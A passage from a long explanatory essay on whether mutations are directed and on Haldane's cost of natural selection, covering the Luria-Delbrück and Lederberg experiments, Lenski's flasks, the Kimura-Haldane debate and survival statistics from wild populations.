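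If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving when the virus arrives. Cultures of the same size should then have similar numbers of survivors, and the variance between cultures (the average squared distance from the mean) should roughly equal the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of survivors depends on when those mutations happened. A bacterium that mutates just before the virus arrives leaves one survivor, while one that mutated four divisions earlier leaves sixteen, and one that mutated ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures will then have few or no survivors, but an occasional culture will have a very large number, known as a "jackpot".

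These invented counts show the difference for ten cultures with 20 survivors between them:

| Hypothesis | Survivors in each culture | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus causes resistance | 2, 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, 1, 4, 0, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bacteria mutated earlier | 0, 1, 0, 0, 16, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 22.2 |

Luria did the experiments and Delbrück the theory. Luria started each culture with at most a few hundred bacteria, few enough that none was likely to be resistant, and let them multiply into the hundreds of millions. Then he spread samples on plates coated with virus and counted the colonies that grew. Ten samples from a single culture gave between 13 and 26 colonies, with a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, so the counting method added no scatter beyond that expected from chance sampling. Samples from twenty separate cultures gave a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. Eleven of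 the twenty had no resistant bacteria, while one had 107.

In another experiment, Luria tested all the bacteria in each of 87 small cultures. The cultures contained 28.6 resistant bacteria on average, but 29 of them contained none. If every bacterium had the same chance of becoming resistant on the plate, the probability of finding none in a given culture would have been e^−28.6, which is less than one in a trillion. On the mutation hypothesis, no mutation had happened in those 29 cultures. The expected share of such cultures is e^−m, where m is the average number of mutations per culture, so a share of one third gives an m of 1.1. Luria and Delbrück calculated from this that a bacterium had about one chance in 300 million of mutating to resistance each time it divided.

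In nearly every experiment, the counts varied even more than the mutation theory predicted, and a second method of estimating the mutation rate gave a figure five times higher than the first. Luria and Delbrück attributed both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations. Neither discrepancy supports the rival hypothesis, which predicted far less variation.

Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved their conclusion only "in our case", and they were right to be careful. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, suggest that the results might have been harder to interpret with another strain of *E. coli*, given what is now known about bacterial defences. Some bacteria have a system called CRISPR-Cas, which copies a piece of an invading virus's DNA into the bacterium's own genome and so helps the bacterium and its descendants recognise that virus. *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ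 Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* gives this as an example of the environmentally acquired immunity that Lamarck's theories suggest. It seems fair to call this directed variation. But the system depends on genes that had to evolve first, and it deals with only one recurring kind of threat, so it wouldn't help a starving bacterium.

### Copying colonies with velvet

Luria and Delbrück inferred from statistics that resistant mutants were there before the virus. Lederberg and Lederberg (1952) showed this more directly in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*. They let *E. coli* grow into a continuous film on a plate without virus, pressed a square of velveteen against it, and then pressed the cloth against several plates coated with virus. The pile of the cloth picked up cells and put them down in the same arrangement. If the virus caused resistance,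 resistant colonies should have appeared in different places on each copy. At least half, and often nearly all, appeared in matching places, so clusters of resistant cells must already have been at those places on the original plate.

The Lederbergs then went back to the original plate, took cells from a spot that had produced resistant colonies on the copies, and grew them in fresh broth without virus. Each round of this raised the proportion of resistant cells about a hundredfold, so four rounds could raise it 100 million times. By then, resistant colonies were common enough to pick out individually. The Lederbergs grew two such lines for about 100 more generations and tested 886 colonies from one and 447 from the other. Every colony was resistant, although neither the bacteria nor any of their ancestors had been exposed to the virus.

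The same procedure yielded bacteria resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. These were still sensitive to the virus, and the virus-resistant bacteria were still sensitive to streptomycin, so handling the bacteria with velvet hadn't caused the resistance. The Lederbergs compared their method to breeding poultry for egg production, where the breeder has to choose a rooster by how well his female relatives lay.

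### Bacteria that seemed to choose their mutations

Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, pointed out that the virus is a poor test for directed mutation because it kills sensitive bacteria soon after they meet it. By 1988 biologists also knew that a bacterium's descendants become resistant only several generations after the mutation, so a mutation in response to the virus would come too late to save the bacterium. The classic experiments had shown that some useful mutations arise before they are needed, but they couldn't have detected any that arise in response to need.

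Cairns and colleagues therefore chose a need that bacteria could survive for days without meeting. They took *E. coli* with a broken gene for digesting lactose and put them on plates where lactose was the only food. The cells couldn't grow, but a mutation that repaired the gene would let them start immediately. In one experiment, each plate had about 20 colonies after two days and gained about 8 more each day after that. When the researchers held back the lactose for one or three days, the colonies appeared that much later. The variation between cultures also looked like a mixture of the two patterns in the fluctuation test, with some jackpots from mutations during growth and an even scatter from mutations on the plates.

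They also checked whether the starving bacteria were mutating in ways that wouldn't help. They looked for resistance to the amino acid valine, which doesn't help a bacterium digest lactose, and found that resistant cells did not accumulate. The bacteria seemed to be producing the mutation they needed and not others, and Cairns and colleagues wrote that bacteria can apparently "choose which mutations they should produce". They suggested that a cell might make varied RNA copies of a gene, then copy whichever one gives a working protein back into its DNA. But they also called their experiments "rather ambiguous" and thought the question too important for three or four experiments to settle.

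Later experiments explained the results without supposing that bacteria choose their mutations. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* describes two main explanations, and in both, mutations occur regardless of whether they help. One is that starvation raises the mutation rate. The other depends on the broken gene being "leaky" in the strain most used in later work, meaning that it still works a little. A cell with many copies of a leaky gene can digest enough lactose to grow slowly. As the cell multiplies, so do the copies, and eventually an ordinary mutation repairs one. Hastings, Slack and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms*, report that some of the bacteria that regained the ability to live on lactose had a repaired gene, while others had multiplied the leaky one more than twentyfold.

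If mutations are undirected, bacteria with a repaired gene should sometimes have useless mutations as well. *Mutability and Importance of a Hypermutable Cell Subpopulation that Produces Stress-Induced Mutants* reports a search for them in 3,437 colonies with a repaired lactose gene. In 8 colonies the bacteria could no longer use the sugar maltose, and in 28 they could no longer make some nutrient. The tests covered only a tiny part of the genome. Scaled up to the whole genome, these counts imply between one and four extra mutations per cell. If a small minority of starving cells do most of the mutating, useless mutations will be hard to find in the whole population and much easier to find among the cells that have repaired the lactose gene, which may also explain the valine result.

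The two camps continued to disagree, though neither explanation requires bacteria to foresee anything. *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* argues against the leaky-gene explanation because that explanation requires about 100,000 unrepaired cells first, whereas colonies with a repaired gene consist purely of repaired cells even at the two-cell stage. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* reports that in a different bacterium, the extra gene copies begin as duplications that arise before starvation. Part of its evidence is a fluctuation test in which the number of mutants varied widely between cultures.

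*Evidence for Retromutagenesis as a Mechanism for Adaptive Mutation in Escherichia coli* describes a stranger possibility, called retromutagenesis. A cell reads one strand of its DNA to make RNA, then uses the RNA to make protein. If that strand is chemically damaged, the cell may misread it and, by luck, make a working enzyme. The enzyme lets the cell feed and copy its DNA, and the copying turns the damage into a permanent mutation. Damage that doesn't help the cell feed doesn't become permanent this way. Helpful damage would therefore be more likely to become a permanent mutation, but the damage itself would still occur at random.

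A general rise in the mutation rate is, in a sense, a response to need, but it doesn't increase the proportion of helpful mutations. If one mutation in a million would help and the rate goes up tenfold, the bacteria get ten times as many helpful mutations and ten times as many of all the others. Biologists often call the extra mutations "adaptive", which is confusing. *Experimental Design to Evaluate Directed Adaptive Mutation in Mammalian Cells* distinguishes "undirected" adaptive mutation from the directed kind, which is the kind Gray needed.

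### Fewer mutations in important genes

Mutations could also be permanently rarer in some parts of the genome than in others. To test this, biologists need to count mutations before selection removes the harmful ones. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, did this with thale cress, a small weed that plant geneticists use as a model organism. They began with 107 lines, each grown for 24 generations from one randomly chosen seed per generation. Because the seeds were chosen at random, selection could remove only mutations that killed or sterilised the plant. They then added 400 new lines and other datasets.

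Monroe and colleagues found 58 per cent fewer mutations within genes than in the DNA nearby. Essential genes, which the plant can't do without, had 37 per cent fewer than other genes according to the main text, though the reduction given in the abstract is two thirds. The proposed cause is that DNA in important genes tends to carry certain chemical marks, or to be wound around proteins that carry them, and some of these marks attract the cell's repair machinery. They concluded that this bias is a product of natural selection, and that it challenges the view of mutation as directionless.

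Other biologists doubted the counts. According to *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, critics found that many of the supposed mutations were sequencing errors, concentrated in the regions that seemed to mutate most, while Monroe and colleagues maintain that their finding survives. The errors would have to be very common to explain all of it. If the true rate were the same everywhere and no errors fell inside genes, genes would appear to mutate 58 per cent less only if the regions outside them had 138 false mutations for every 100 real ones. A smaller share of errors would still exaggerate the difference.

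Monroe and colleagues also found that, in wild plants, rare variants made up a smaller share of the variation within genes than outside them. They took this as supporting evidence that fewer new mutations were arising within genes. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, showed that selection against harmful mutations could in principle produce the same pattern without any difference in mutation rate. In July 2023, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues amended the original article in *Author Correction*. Repair plausibly works better in some regions than in others, but the figure of 58 per cent needs to be recalculated using mutations that both sides accept as real.

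Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that mutations answer to need. Monroe and colleagues compare the bias to loaded dice that seldom land on low numbers. Loaded dice favour the same numbers whatever the player needs. Thale cress would have fewer mutations in its essential genes in wet and dry years alike, and the bias would not make a mutation for drought resistance any more likely during a drought than before it. A mutation that answered to need would arise less often if it were useless. The mutations in thale cress, like those in the Lederbergs' bacteria, seem to arise just as often whether or not they are useful.

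A bias of this kind can still affect how a population adapts. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes an experiment in which biologists exposed 192 lines of *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines came from strains with a defect that makes certain chemical changes to DNA especially common. The kinds of resistance mutation that evolved depended partly on which changes were common in the strain.

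### Twelve flasks

On 24 February 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single genotype in identical flasks to test whether undirected mutation makes evolution unpredictable. Every day, researchers transfer 1 per cent of each culture to fresh medium, where glucose is the food that runs out first (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The bacteria have to multiply a hundredfold to recover, which takes between six and seven doublings, so 75 days is about 500 generations. Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later. The experiment has now passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

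The daily transfer removes 99 per cent of the population at random, so these losses favour no variant on average. A variant spreads by multiplying faster than the others between transfers. All twelve populations came to multiply faster, as we would expect if selection pushes populations under the same conditions in the same direction. McShea made this argument about the flightless rails.

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when there is oxygen. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that a lineage in one flask evolved the ability to use it. Bacteria from that lineage can all do so in samples from generation 32,000 onwards, but not in earlier ones. Bacteria that couldn't use citrate persisted in the same flask even after the citrate users had become the majority. Minnich and Hovde note in *Evolutionary poker lacks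 a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that no other flask had produced citrate users in the twenty years since.

Citrate use may have evolved so late and only once because the necessary mutation was extremely rare but equally likely at any time, or because it helped only bacteria that already had certain other mutations. Lenski's group tested these explanations by restarting populations from frozen samples. If the mutation were simply rare, populations restarted from early samples should evolve citrate use as often as those restarted from late ones. Instead, citrate users evolved again from some of the later samples but from none of the early ones. Before it could use citrate, the lineage had apparently acquired one or more mutations that made this ability more likely to evolve.

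Minnich and Hovde dispute the importance many biologists give to history here. A step that is rare in Lenski's flasks might be common in other conditions, for instance if citrate were the only food. The replays didn't test such conditions, but they do show that history mattered in the ones Lenski chose.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould claimed that if the history of life were rerun, the outcome would be radically different. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* describes experiments with microbes as one way to test this claim. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* separates two senses of Gould's word "contingency". It can mean that the same starting point can lead to different results, or that the result can depend on the starting point. Lenski's experiment showed both, since twelve identical populations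 diverged and replays from different samples had different results, but much of what happened was the same in every flask. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports a similar mixture, including "frequent historical contingency", in bacteria that had exhausted their food. With so much repeated, Gould's claim was too sweeping, at least for bacteria in flasks over a few decades.

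### What a hidden guide could still do

These experiments count heavily against a guide who regularly supplies bacteria with the mutations they need. They can't exclude one who acts rarely, because a few extra mutations would be indistinguishable from chance variation, as Sober's argument about hidden variables implies. Luria's 87 cultures had about 96 mutations in total, give or take ten, so nobody could tell if a guide had caused three of them. More cultures would reduce the share of mutations a guide could cause unnoticed, but never to zero.

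A guide who knows the future would be even harder to detect. Suppose an experimenter grows a set of cultures and then tosses a coin to decide which ones to expose to the virus. If bacteria mutated in response to the virus, they could do so only after the toss, and the number of resistant bacteria would vary much less between cultures than Luria and Delbrück found. But a guide who knew how the coin would land could put mutations into the right cultures days earlier, and the mutants would multiply into jackpots that looked like those produced by chance. Sequencing the exposed and unexposed cultures would reveal the interference if the guide did this often, but not if he did it once.

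Lenski's replays show how often citrate mutations arise from a given starting point. They could not reveal whether a guide caused the decisive mutation, which was a single event in one flask.

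## Population genetics: how many deaths one improvement costs

If mutations don't arise in response to need, selection has to spread the useful ones through deaths and failures to breed. In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many of these it takes for one allele to replace another throughout a population. His paper, *The Cost of Natural Selection*, appears in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He found that spreading a slightly useful allele takes about as many deaths as spreading a very useful one, and that the total is large enough to limit how fast a species can evolve. Population geneticists have argued about that limit ever since.

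Haldane began with a problem familiar to breeders. Only one cow in a hundred may combine all the qualities a cattle breeder wants, but the breeder can't cull even half of the herd's cows, because cattle breed too slowly to replace them. Wild populations have the same difficulty. Birds can halve the proportion of conspicuous peppered moths in a single day. Haldane reasoned that if ten other inherited characters had been under equally strong selection when soot blackened the trees, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. It could have survived ten such episodes if they had occurred in ten different centuries.

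### Why the strength of selection cancels out

The calculation is simplest for haploid organisms, which have one copy of each gene. Suppose a fraction p of the population carries a favoured allele, and non-carriers survive to breed at 1 − s times the rate of carriers, where s measures the strength of selection. Non-carriers make up 1 − p of the population, so the number of selective deaths in one generation, excluding deaths from causes that affect both types equally, is s(1 − p) times the population size.

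Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, give a short version of the next step. When s is small, the favoured allele's share rises by about sp(1 − p) in each generation. Dividing the deaths by the progress gives the price of each small increase in p:

s(1 − p) / sp(1 − p) = 1/p

The strength of selection has disappeared. Adding up this price from the starting share, p0, to 1 gives the cost of the whole substitution, in multiples of the population size:

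D = ∫ dp/p = −ln p0

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula implies that every doubling of the allele's share requires the same number of selective deaths, ln 2 (about 0.69) times the population size, whether the share rises from one in a million to two in a million or from half to the whole. An allele that starts at one in a million must double its share about 20 times to spread to the whole population. In a population of a million, that takes about 20 × 0.69 million, or 13.8 million, selective deaths. Two thirds of them happen before the allele reaches 1 per cent.

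Stronger selection kills more individuals per generation, but for fewer generations. With s at 0.1, the allele goes from one in a million to all but one in a million in about 280 generations. With s at 0.01, it takes about 2,800 generations, and the total number of deaths is the same. The total changes when selection is very strong. If everyone without the allele died at once, almost nobody would be left, but the deaths would add up to only one population-size.

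Most animals are diploid, with two copies of each gene. Without dominance, one favoured copy gives half the benefit of two, so the three types have fitnesses of 1, 1 − s and 1 − 2s. Write q for 1 − p. If mating is random, a fraction 2pq of the population has one favoured copy and q² has none, so the selective deaths per generation are

2pq × s + q² × 2s = 2sq(p + q) = 2sq

The favoured allele's share still rises by about spq, so the deaths per unit of increase are 2/p and the total is −2 ln p0, both in multiples of the population size. For an allele that starts at one in a million, the total is 27.6 times the population size. The total is double because it counts everyone's shortfall in fitness relative to individuals with two favoured copies, who hardly exist while the allele is rare.

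The number of deaths required depends on dominance. For a fully dominant allele, it is −ln p0 times the population size, as in haploids. For a fully recessive allele, which helps only individuals with two copies, it is about 105 times the population size even if the allele starts at 1 per cent, because selection can hardly act on it while it is rare. Haldane thought most substitutions would require between 10 and 100 times the population size, and he took 30 as representative.

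### One substitution in 300 generations

A population can spread these deaths over many generations. If selective deaths amount to 10 per cent of the population in each generation, the deaths needed for one substitution take 30 / 0.1, or 300, generations to accumulate. (The one-in-a-million example gives 276.) Several substitutions can be under way at once, but on average one will finish every 300 generations.

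Haldane had little evidence for the 10 per cent figure. In a London district, 95.5 per cent of all babies survived birth and their first month, compared with 98.5 per cent of those in the best range of birth weights, so differences in weight accounted for the deaths of about 3 per cent of babies. Selection on the peppered moth had been much stronger. By Haldane's formula, a species can make one substitution every 43 generations if selection halves its capacity to reproduce, but he doubted that such strong selection was common. He also expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

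If two related species differ in 1,000 genes, they would need at least 300,000 generations to become so different. A survey of mammal fossils had suggested that a new species takes about 500,000 years to form. Haldane considered the agreement satisfactory and didn't think he had found a dilemma. He thought the number of deaths each improvement requires helped to explain why organs such as the eye evolve so slowly.

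He also considered whether a population could reduce the number of deaths by selecting several alleles together. Among a trillion bacteria, one might carry three useful mutations that each have a frequency of one in 10,000. Its descendants could take over faster than three separate mutants would, but because they start at a frequency of one in a trillion, their takeover requires deaths totaling 27.6 times the population size. Three separate substitutions require 9.2 times the population size each, for the same total.

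### Kimura's two-year interval

Biologists began to speak of "Haldane's dilemma" when they learned how fast proteins change. Kimura (1968), in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, compared the same proteins in different mammals, and in mammals and birds. A stretch of 100 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, had changed by about one amino acid every 28 million years. Such a stretch is encoded by 300 pairs of DNA letters, and Kimura put the mammalian genome at 4 billion pairs, enough for about 13 million stretches. If all of them changed at the same rate, an amino acid would change somewhere in the genome's proteins every 2.1 years. Some DNA changes don't alter the protein, and counting these as well shortens the interval to about 1.8 years, which Kimura rounded to one substitution every two years.

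With a generation of four years, that means two substitutions per generation, or 600 times Haldane's rate. At 30 population-sizes of selective deaths each, they would require 60 population-sizes of deaths per generation. By Haldane's formula, an animal with every favoured allele would have to leave e^60, or about 10^26, times as many offspring as the average animal. Kimura concluded that no mammal could tolerate so many selective deaths.

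He proposed that most of these substitutions were neutral or nearly so, meaning that selection had hardly affected them. A neutral allele can still spread through a whole population by genetic drift, the chance variation in how many offspring individuals leave. N diploid animals carry 2N copies of a gene, so a new neutral mutation in one copy has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually replacing all the others. If each copy mutates at a rate u, the population produces 2Nu new mutations per generation, and 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u of them go on to spread. The rate of substitution therefore equals the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population, and substitution requires no selective deaths.

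Noboru Sueoka and Ernst Freese had already suggested that differences in DNA composition between bacteria might reflect mutation with hardly any selection. But *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution* dates the subject's real beginning to Kimura's "daring challenge to evolutionary orthodoxy". The creationist Walter ReMine later argued that Haldane's limit leaves too little time for humans and apes to have diverged. But TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* explains that most of the differences probably spread by drift, and others by hitchhiking on nearby selected genes, so they don't each need separate selective deaths.

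Kimura's argument assumes that selection would have to account for change throughout the genome. If selection instead drove only one substitution in a hundred, it would drive one every 200 years, or every 50 generations, which is still six times Haldane's rate but no longer absurd. However, *Substitution load revisited* cites recent work suggesting that adaptation explains a large share of amino-acid changes, so Kimura's neutral theory alone may not remove the conflict with Haldane's limit.

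### An animal that never existed

Between 1968 and 1972, John Maynard Smith, Joseph Felsenstein, Masatoshi Nei and Warren Ewens criticised Kimura's cost argument, according to *Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load*. Ewens objected to comparing the average animal with one that has every favoured allele. If 100 alleles are spreading independently through a haploid population and each has reached 50 per cent, the chance that an individual has all of them is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. No such individual has ever lived, so it doesn't matter that it would have needed an impossible number of offspring.

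Ewens compared the average with the best individual likely to exist. Fitness is relative here, with the population's average set at 1. If each favoured allele gives an advantage of s and one substitution finishes every n generations, the variance in fitness is about s/n, and its square root is the standard deviation. In a population of a million, the fittest individual should be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If we allow that individual a 10 per cent advantage, then

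4.9 × √(s/n) = 0.1

When s is 0.01, n is 24, so the population can complete a substitution about every 20 generations instead of every 300. Weaker selection allows an even faster rate. By this measure, the population could complete two substitutions per generation if each allele improved fitness by only 0.02 per cent.

Ewens dropped Haldane's assumption that the ideal genotype is present, but kept his figure of 10 per cent. Ewens's calculation shows that rapid evolution doesn't require any individual to be impossibly fertile. It doesn't settle whether the population as a whole produces enough offspring to replace the individuals that selection removes.

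### Deaths that would happen anyway

Suppose that 1,000 seedlings sprout in a clearing with room for 100 trees. Crowding will kill 900 of them whether or not they differ genetically. If some seedlings carry an allele that makes them grow slightly faster, they will take more than their share of the places, and the allele will spread without reducing the number of trees. Some of the 900 deaths will then be selective, but the total will be the same as without selection.

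Biologists call this soft selection. Differences in fitness depend on which competitors are present and may vanish when there is plenty of room. Under hard selection, the worse type has the same relative disadvantage even when it has few competitors. For example, a frost that kills tender seedlings also kills them in an empty clearing.

Under soft selection, selective deaths need not put an extra burden on the population. Haldane had partly anticipated this, pointing out that where crowding limits a species' numbers, a moderate fall in its capacity to reproduce has little effect on population size. Even if overcrowding causes disease that kills 90 per cent of moth caterpillars, birds can still select among the adults that emerge. He worried more about the edge of a species' range, where a harsh climate limits its numbers and it needs nearly all its offspring to replace those that die.

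Nunney (2003), in *The cost of natural selection revisited*, accepts that soft selection removes the threat to the population, but doubts that we can rely on it in general. Soft selection depends on competition within a species, whereas a changing climate or a new predator can kill badly adapted animals that have no competitors. Even when selection is entirely soft, only 900 seedling deaths are available for it in that clearing. If faster evolution would require more deaths than that, the population won't necessarily shrink. Kimura and Crow point out that it may evolve more slowly instead, though it might eventually lose out to a competing species that can evolve faster.

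### Letting one death count for many genes

Maynard Smith replied to Kimura within seven months, in *"Haldane's dilemma" and the rate of evolution* (1968). Haldane had assumed that each gene affects survival independently, so that the deaths required for separate substitutions add up. Maynard Smith considered truncation selection, in which the least fit half of the population dies in each generation. Breeders do much the same when they rank a flock and keep the best half. John Sved also argued that truncation selection could allow rapid evolution with a tolerable number of deaths.

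Suppose that 100 genes in a haploid population each have a favoured allele at a frequency of 50 per cent. Individuals have 50 favoured alleles on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the half with the fewest favoured alleles dies, the survivors have 54 on average. The deaths of half the population have therefore raised the frequency of all 100 alleles from 50 to 54 per cent in one generation.

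If each gene affected survival independently, raising one allele from 50 to 54 per cent would require the selective deaths of 7.4 per cent of the population. The proportion surviving selection at all 100 genes would be 0.926^100, or about one in 2,200. Truncation requires far fewer deaths because an individual that dies for having too few favoured alleles typically lacks many of them, and its death helps all of those missing alleles to spread.

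In nature, competition for a fixed number of nesting sites or territories could rank animals almost as a breeder would. Selection remains nearly as efficient even when the cut-off is quite blurred. A more serious problem is that Maynard Smith assumed the surviving half could always produce enough young to restore the population. *Substitution load revisited* points out that it is therefore unclear how much of the reduction in deaths comes from the way genes combine and how much from the assumed unlimited supply of offspring.

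Interactions between genes can also increase the number of deaths a substitution requires. Kimura and Crow calculated this number for two alleles substituted together in a haploid population, each starting at a frequency of one in a thousand. It is 13.8 times the population size if the alleles act independently, but about 1,006 times if each is useless without the other. While both are rare, hardly any individual has the pair, so selection is very slow. Truncation selection avoids this problem because it ranks individuals against the current population, and even one favoured allele can raise an individual's rank. Grant and Flake (1974), in *Solutions to the Cost-of-Selection Dilemma*, argued that the conditions for rapid change, including suitable interactions and linkage between genes, are not unusual in higher organisms.

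### How far the supply of offspring goes

Nei and Felsenstein looked for a limit that doesn't need an ideal individual. *Substitution load revisited* describes their shared model, in which each adult in a haploid population has k offspring left after the deaths that selection can't affect. Only one of them has to survive to replace the parent, so selection can remove the other k − 1. If one substitution finishes every n generations and the genes affect survival independently, selection cuts average survival by a factor of e^(−D/n) in each generation, where D is −ln p0. The population can replace itself only if k makes up for that cut, which gives

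n = −ln p0 / ln k

For an allele that starts at one in 10,000, a k of 1.1 gives 97 generations between substitutions. Haldane's formula gives a similar figure for haploids, because his 10 per cent is roughly equivalent to a k of 1.1. But the interval falls to 13 generations if k is 2, and to 4 if k is 10, as it would be for human couples who had twenty children and lost none except to selection. Haldane's 10 per cent was a guess, and in experiments with thale cress a much larger share of deaths was selective.

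The number of deaths also depends on the allele's starting frequency. If the allele is already at 10 per cent when conditions change, the deaths total only 2.3 times the population size instead of 9.2 times, so a population can adapt much faster from variation that is already common than by waiting for new mutations. A gradual change in the environment also helps a little. In an example from Kimura and Crow, spreading the change over 20,000 generations reduces the deaths from 13.8 to 11.3 times the population size, because the allele has become more common by the time it is useful.

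These reductions still don't make Kimura's original rate feasible. For two substitutions per generation, n is 0.5, and with a starting frequency of one in 10,000, k would have to be 100 million, far more young than any mammal has. Neutral substitutions remain the most plausible explanation for most of the changes, unless selection ranks individuals so efficiently that one death counts towards a huge number of substitutions.

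Nei and Felsenstein disagreed about what happens when the supply of offspring limits how fast a population can evolve. Nei had in mind a crowded population of constant size, which evolves only as fast as that supply allows but is in no danger of extinction. Felsenstein considered a population whose environment keeps getting worse. Such a population dies out if it can't produce enough offspring to adapt in time. In *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, Kimura asked how many favoured alleles could spread at once. He calculated that if 10 per cent of reproduction is available for selection, the number must stay below about 5 per cent of the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. For an effective population of 10,000, the limit is about 500 alleles.

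### Nunney's simulated extinctions

Nunney tested Haldane's limit in the conditions that worried Felsenstein. He simulated diploid populations in an environment that changed at a steady rate, so that every T generations they needed a new allele at each of one to seven genes. He used hard selection, but females had more young when the population was small. Nunney shortened T until populations began to die out, and defined the cost of selection as the shortest interval at which the population survived in all twenty runs. As a check, he also ran twenty simulations at each of three slightly longer intervals.

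The safe interval increased linearly with the number of genes, starting from a fixed amount. Both the fixed amount and the increase per gene depended mainly on how many new mutations appeared per gene in each generation. The figures below are calculated from the lines Nunney fitted to populations of 5,000, in which he varied the mutation rate. Each population size is the size a real population would need to get the same supply of mutations at a rate of five per million copies of a gene.

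| New mutations per gene per generation | Equivalent population size | Safe interval for one gene (generations) | Safe interval for seven genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 8 | 35 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 17 | 87 |
| 0.25 | 25,000 | 69 | 224 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 195 | 461 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 498 | 909 |

At Haldane's rate, replacing one gene would take 300 generations and replacing seven would take 2,100. Large populations evolved much faster. Nunney attributes much of the difference to Haldane's assumption that selective deaths are fixed at 10 per cent. When a badly adapted population shrinks, crowding kills fewer of its members, so a larger share of the remaining deaths can be selective.

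Small populations did much worse, and for a single gene the smallest supply of mutations gave a longer interval than Haldane's. The shortage of mutations explains only part of this. With 0.25 new mutations per generation, one arrives every four generations on average, but the population needs 69 generations to adapt safely. Most useful mutations disappear by chance while still rare, which wastes the selective deaths that had helped them spread. Haldane left this out because he assumed the favoured allele's share would rise in every generation.

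Nunney also raised the maximum number of young per female from 10 to 500, and the safe interval hardly changed. Nunney had built the model so that a population one full step behind its environment could only just replace itself, however fertile its females were. At that point, one in five young survived when the maximum was 10, and one in 250 when it was 500. The more fertile females therefore faced a harsher environment. Because the simulations don't show how much the extra young would have helped in the same environment, the result doesn't contradict the formula in which a larger k allows faster evolution.

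## Observations of wild populations: who dies, and whether selection is the cause

Haldane's speed limit depends on his guess that selective deaths amount to about 10 per cent of a population in each generation. Biologists can check this guess by observing wild populations. Counting deaths is fairly easy, but it is much harder to work out how many are selective, because a seedling that died from poor adaptation can look the same as one that died by chance.

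### How many young survive

If a population stays the same size, each pair of parents leaves two surviving offspring on average, however many they produce. Species that produce many young therefore lose nearly all of them. Darwin marked the native weed seedlings that came up on a cleared plot three feet by two. No other plants were there to choke them, but 295 of the 357 seedlings (83 per cent) died, killed mostly by slugs and insects.

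Crouse, Crowder and Caswell (1987), in *A Stage-Based Population Model for Loggerhead Sea Turtles*, put the yearly survival of loggerheads at between 67 and 81 per cent, depending on age. That doesn't sound alarming, but a loggerhead takes about 22 years to start breeding. Multiplying the yearly figures together gives an egg about one chance in 1,100 of getting that far. (The population was shrinking, so turtles in a stable one would need better odds.)

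Humans have few children and look after them, but they too used to lose many. In *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, Volk and Atkinson (2013) found that about a quarter of babies in past societies died in their first year and that nearly half of all children died before growing up.

### Why most deaths may be luck

Suppose that 10 per cent of one type of seed survive and 11 per cent of another. Out of 1,000 seeds of each type, 900 of the first die and 890 of the second. Only 10 of the first type's 900 deaths are selective, and nobody could say which 10. In an equal mixture, a seed's type accounts for less than 0.03 per cent of the variance in survival. But the second type still leaves 10 per cent more survivors in every generation, enough to take it from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations.

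Snyder, Ellner and Hooker (2021), in *Time and Chance*, define luck as the variation in outcomes among individuals with the same chances of surviving, growing and breeding. They compare it with the effect of traits, which they define as anything fixed for life, such as a genotype, a birth date or the spot where a seed lands. In most of their case studies, luck accounted for far more of the variation in lifetime offspring than traits did. Luck early in life mattered most, because it largely determined whether an individual ever bred. Among plants of the American sagebrush steppe, for example, having few competitors at birth was very important for survival, but chance differences in growth and survival over the first ten years, especially the first, had a much larger effect.

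Snyder and Ellner (2018) had already found in *Pluck or Luck* that luck usually outweighs differences in quality between individuals, even when those differences are substantial. Both conclusions come from models, many of them fitted to field data, and the effect of an unmeasured trait could be mistaken for luck. But many of the traits are not heritable, so genes must account for even less of the variation than traits do.

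Luck averages out over a large population, which is why the better seeds in the example win, but it averages out less well in a small one. Among Florida scrub jays with a complete family tree, the five most successful females fledged more young than the 250 least successful combined. Snyder and colleagues cite a genetic study of these birds that found drift was the main cause of changes in allele frequency.

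### Selective deaths in pots of thale cress

In *Substitution load revisited*, Joseph Matheson, Moises Exposito-Alonso and Joanna Masel tried to replace Haldane's 10 per cent with a measurement. They start with reproductive excess, which they define for each stage of life as the number of individuals that a population of the best genotype present would have at the end of that stage, minus the number it needs to avoid shrinking. Suppose 100 plants make 1,000 seeds each, one seed in 100 lands on suitable ground, and half of those grow up. Replacing the 100 parents takes 20,000 of the 100,000 seeds, leaving an excess of 80,000.

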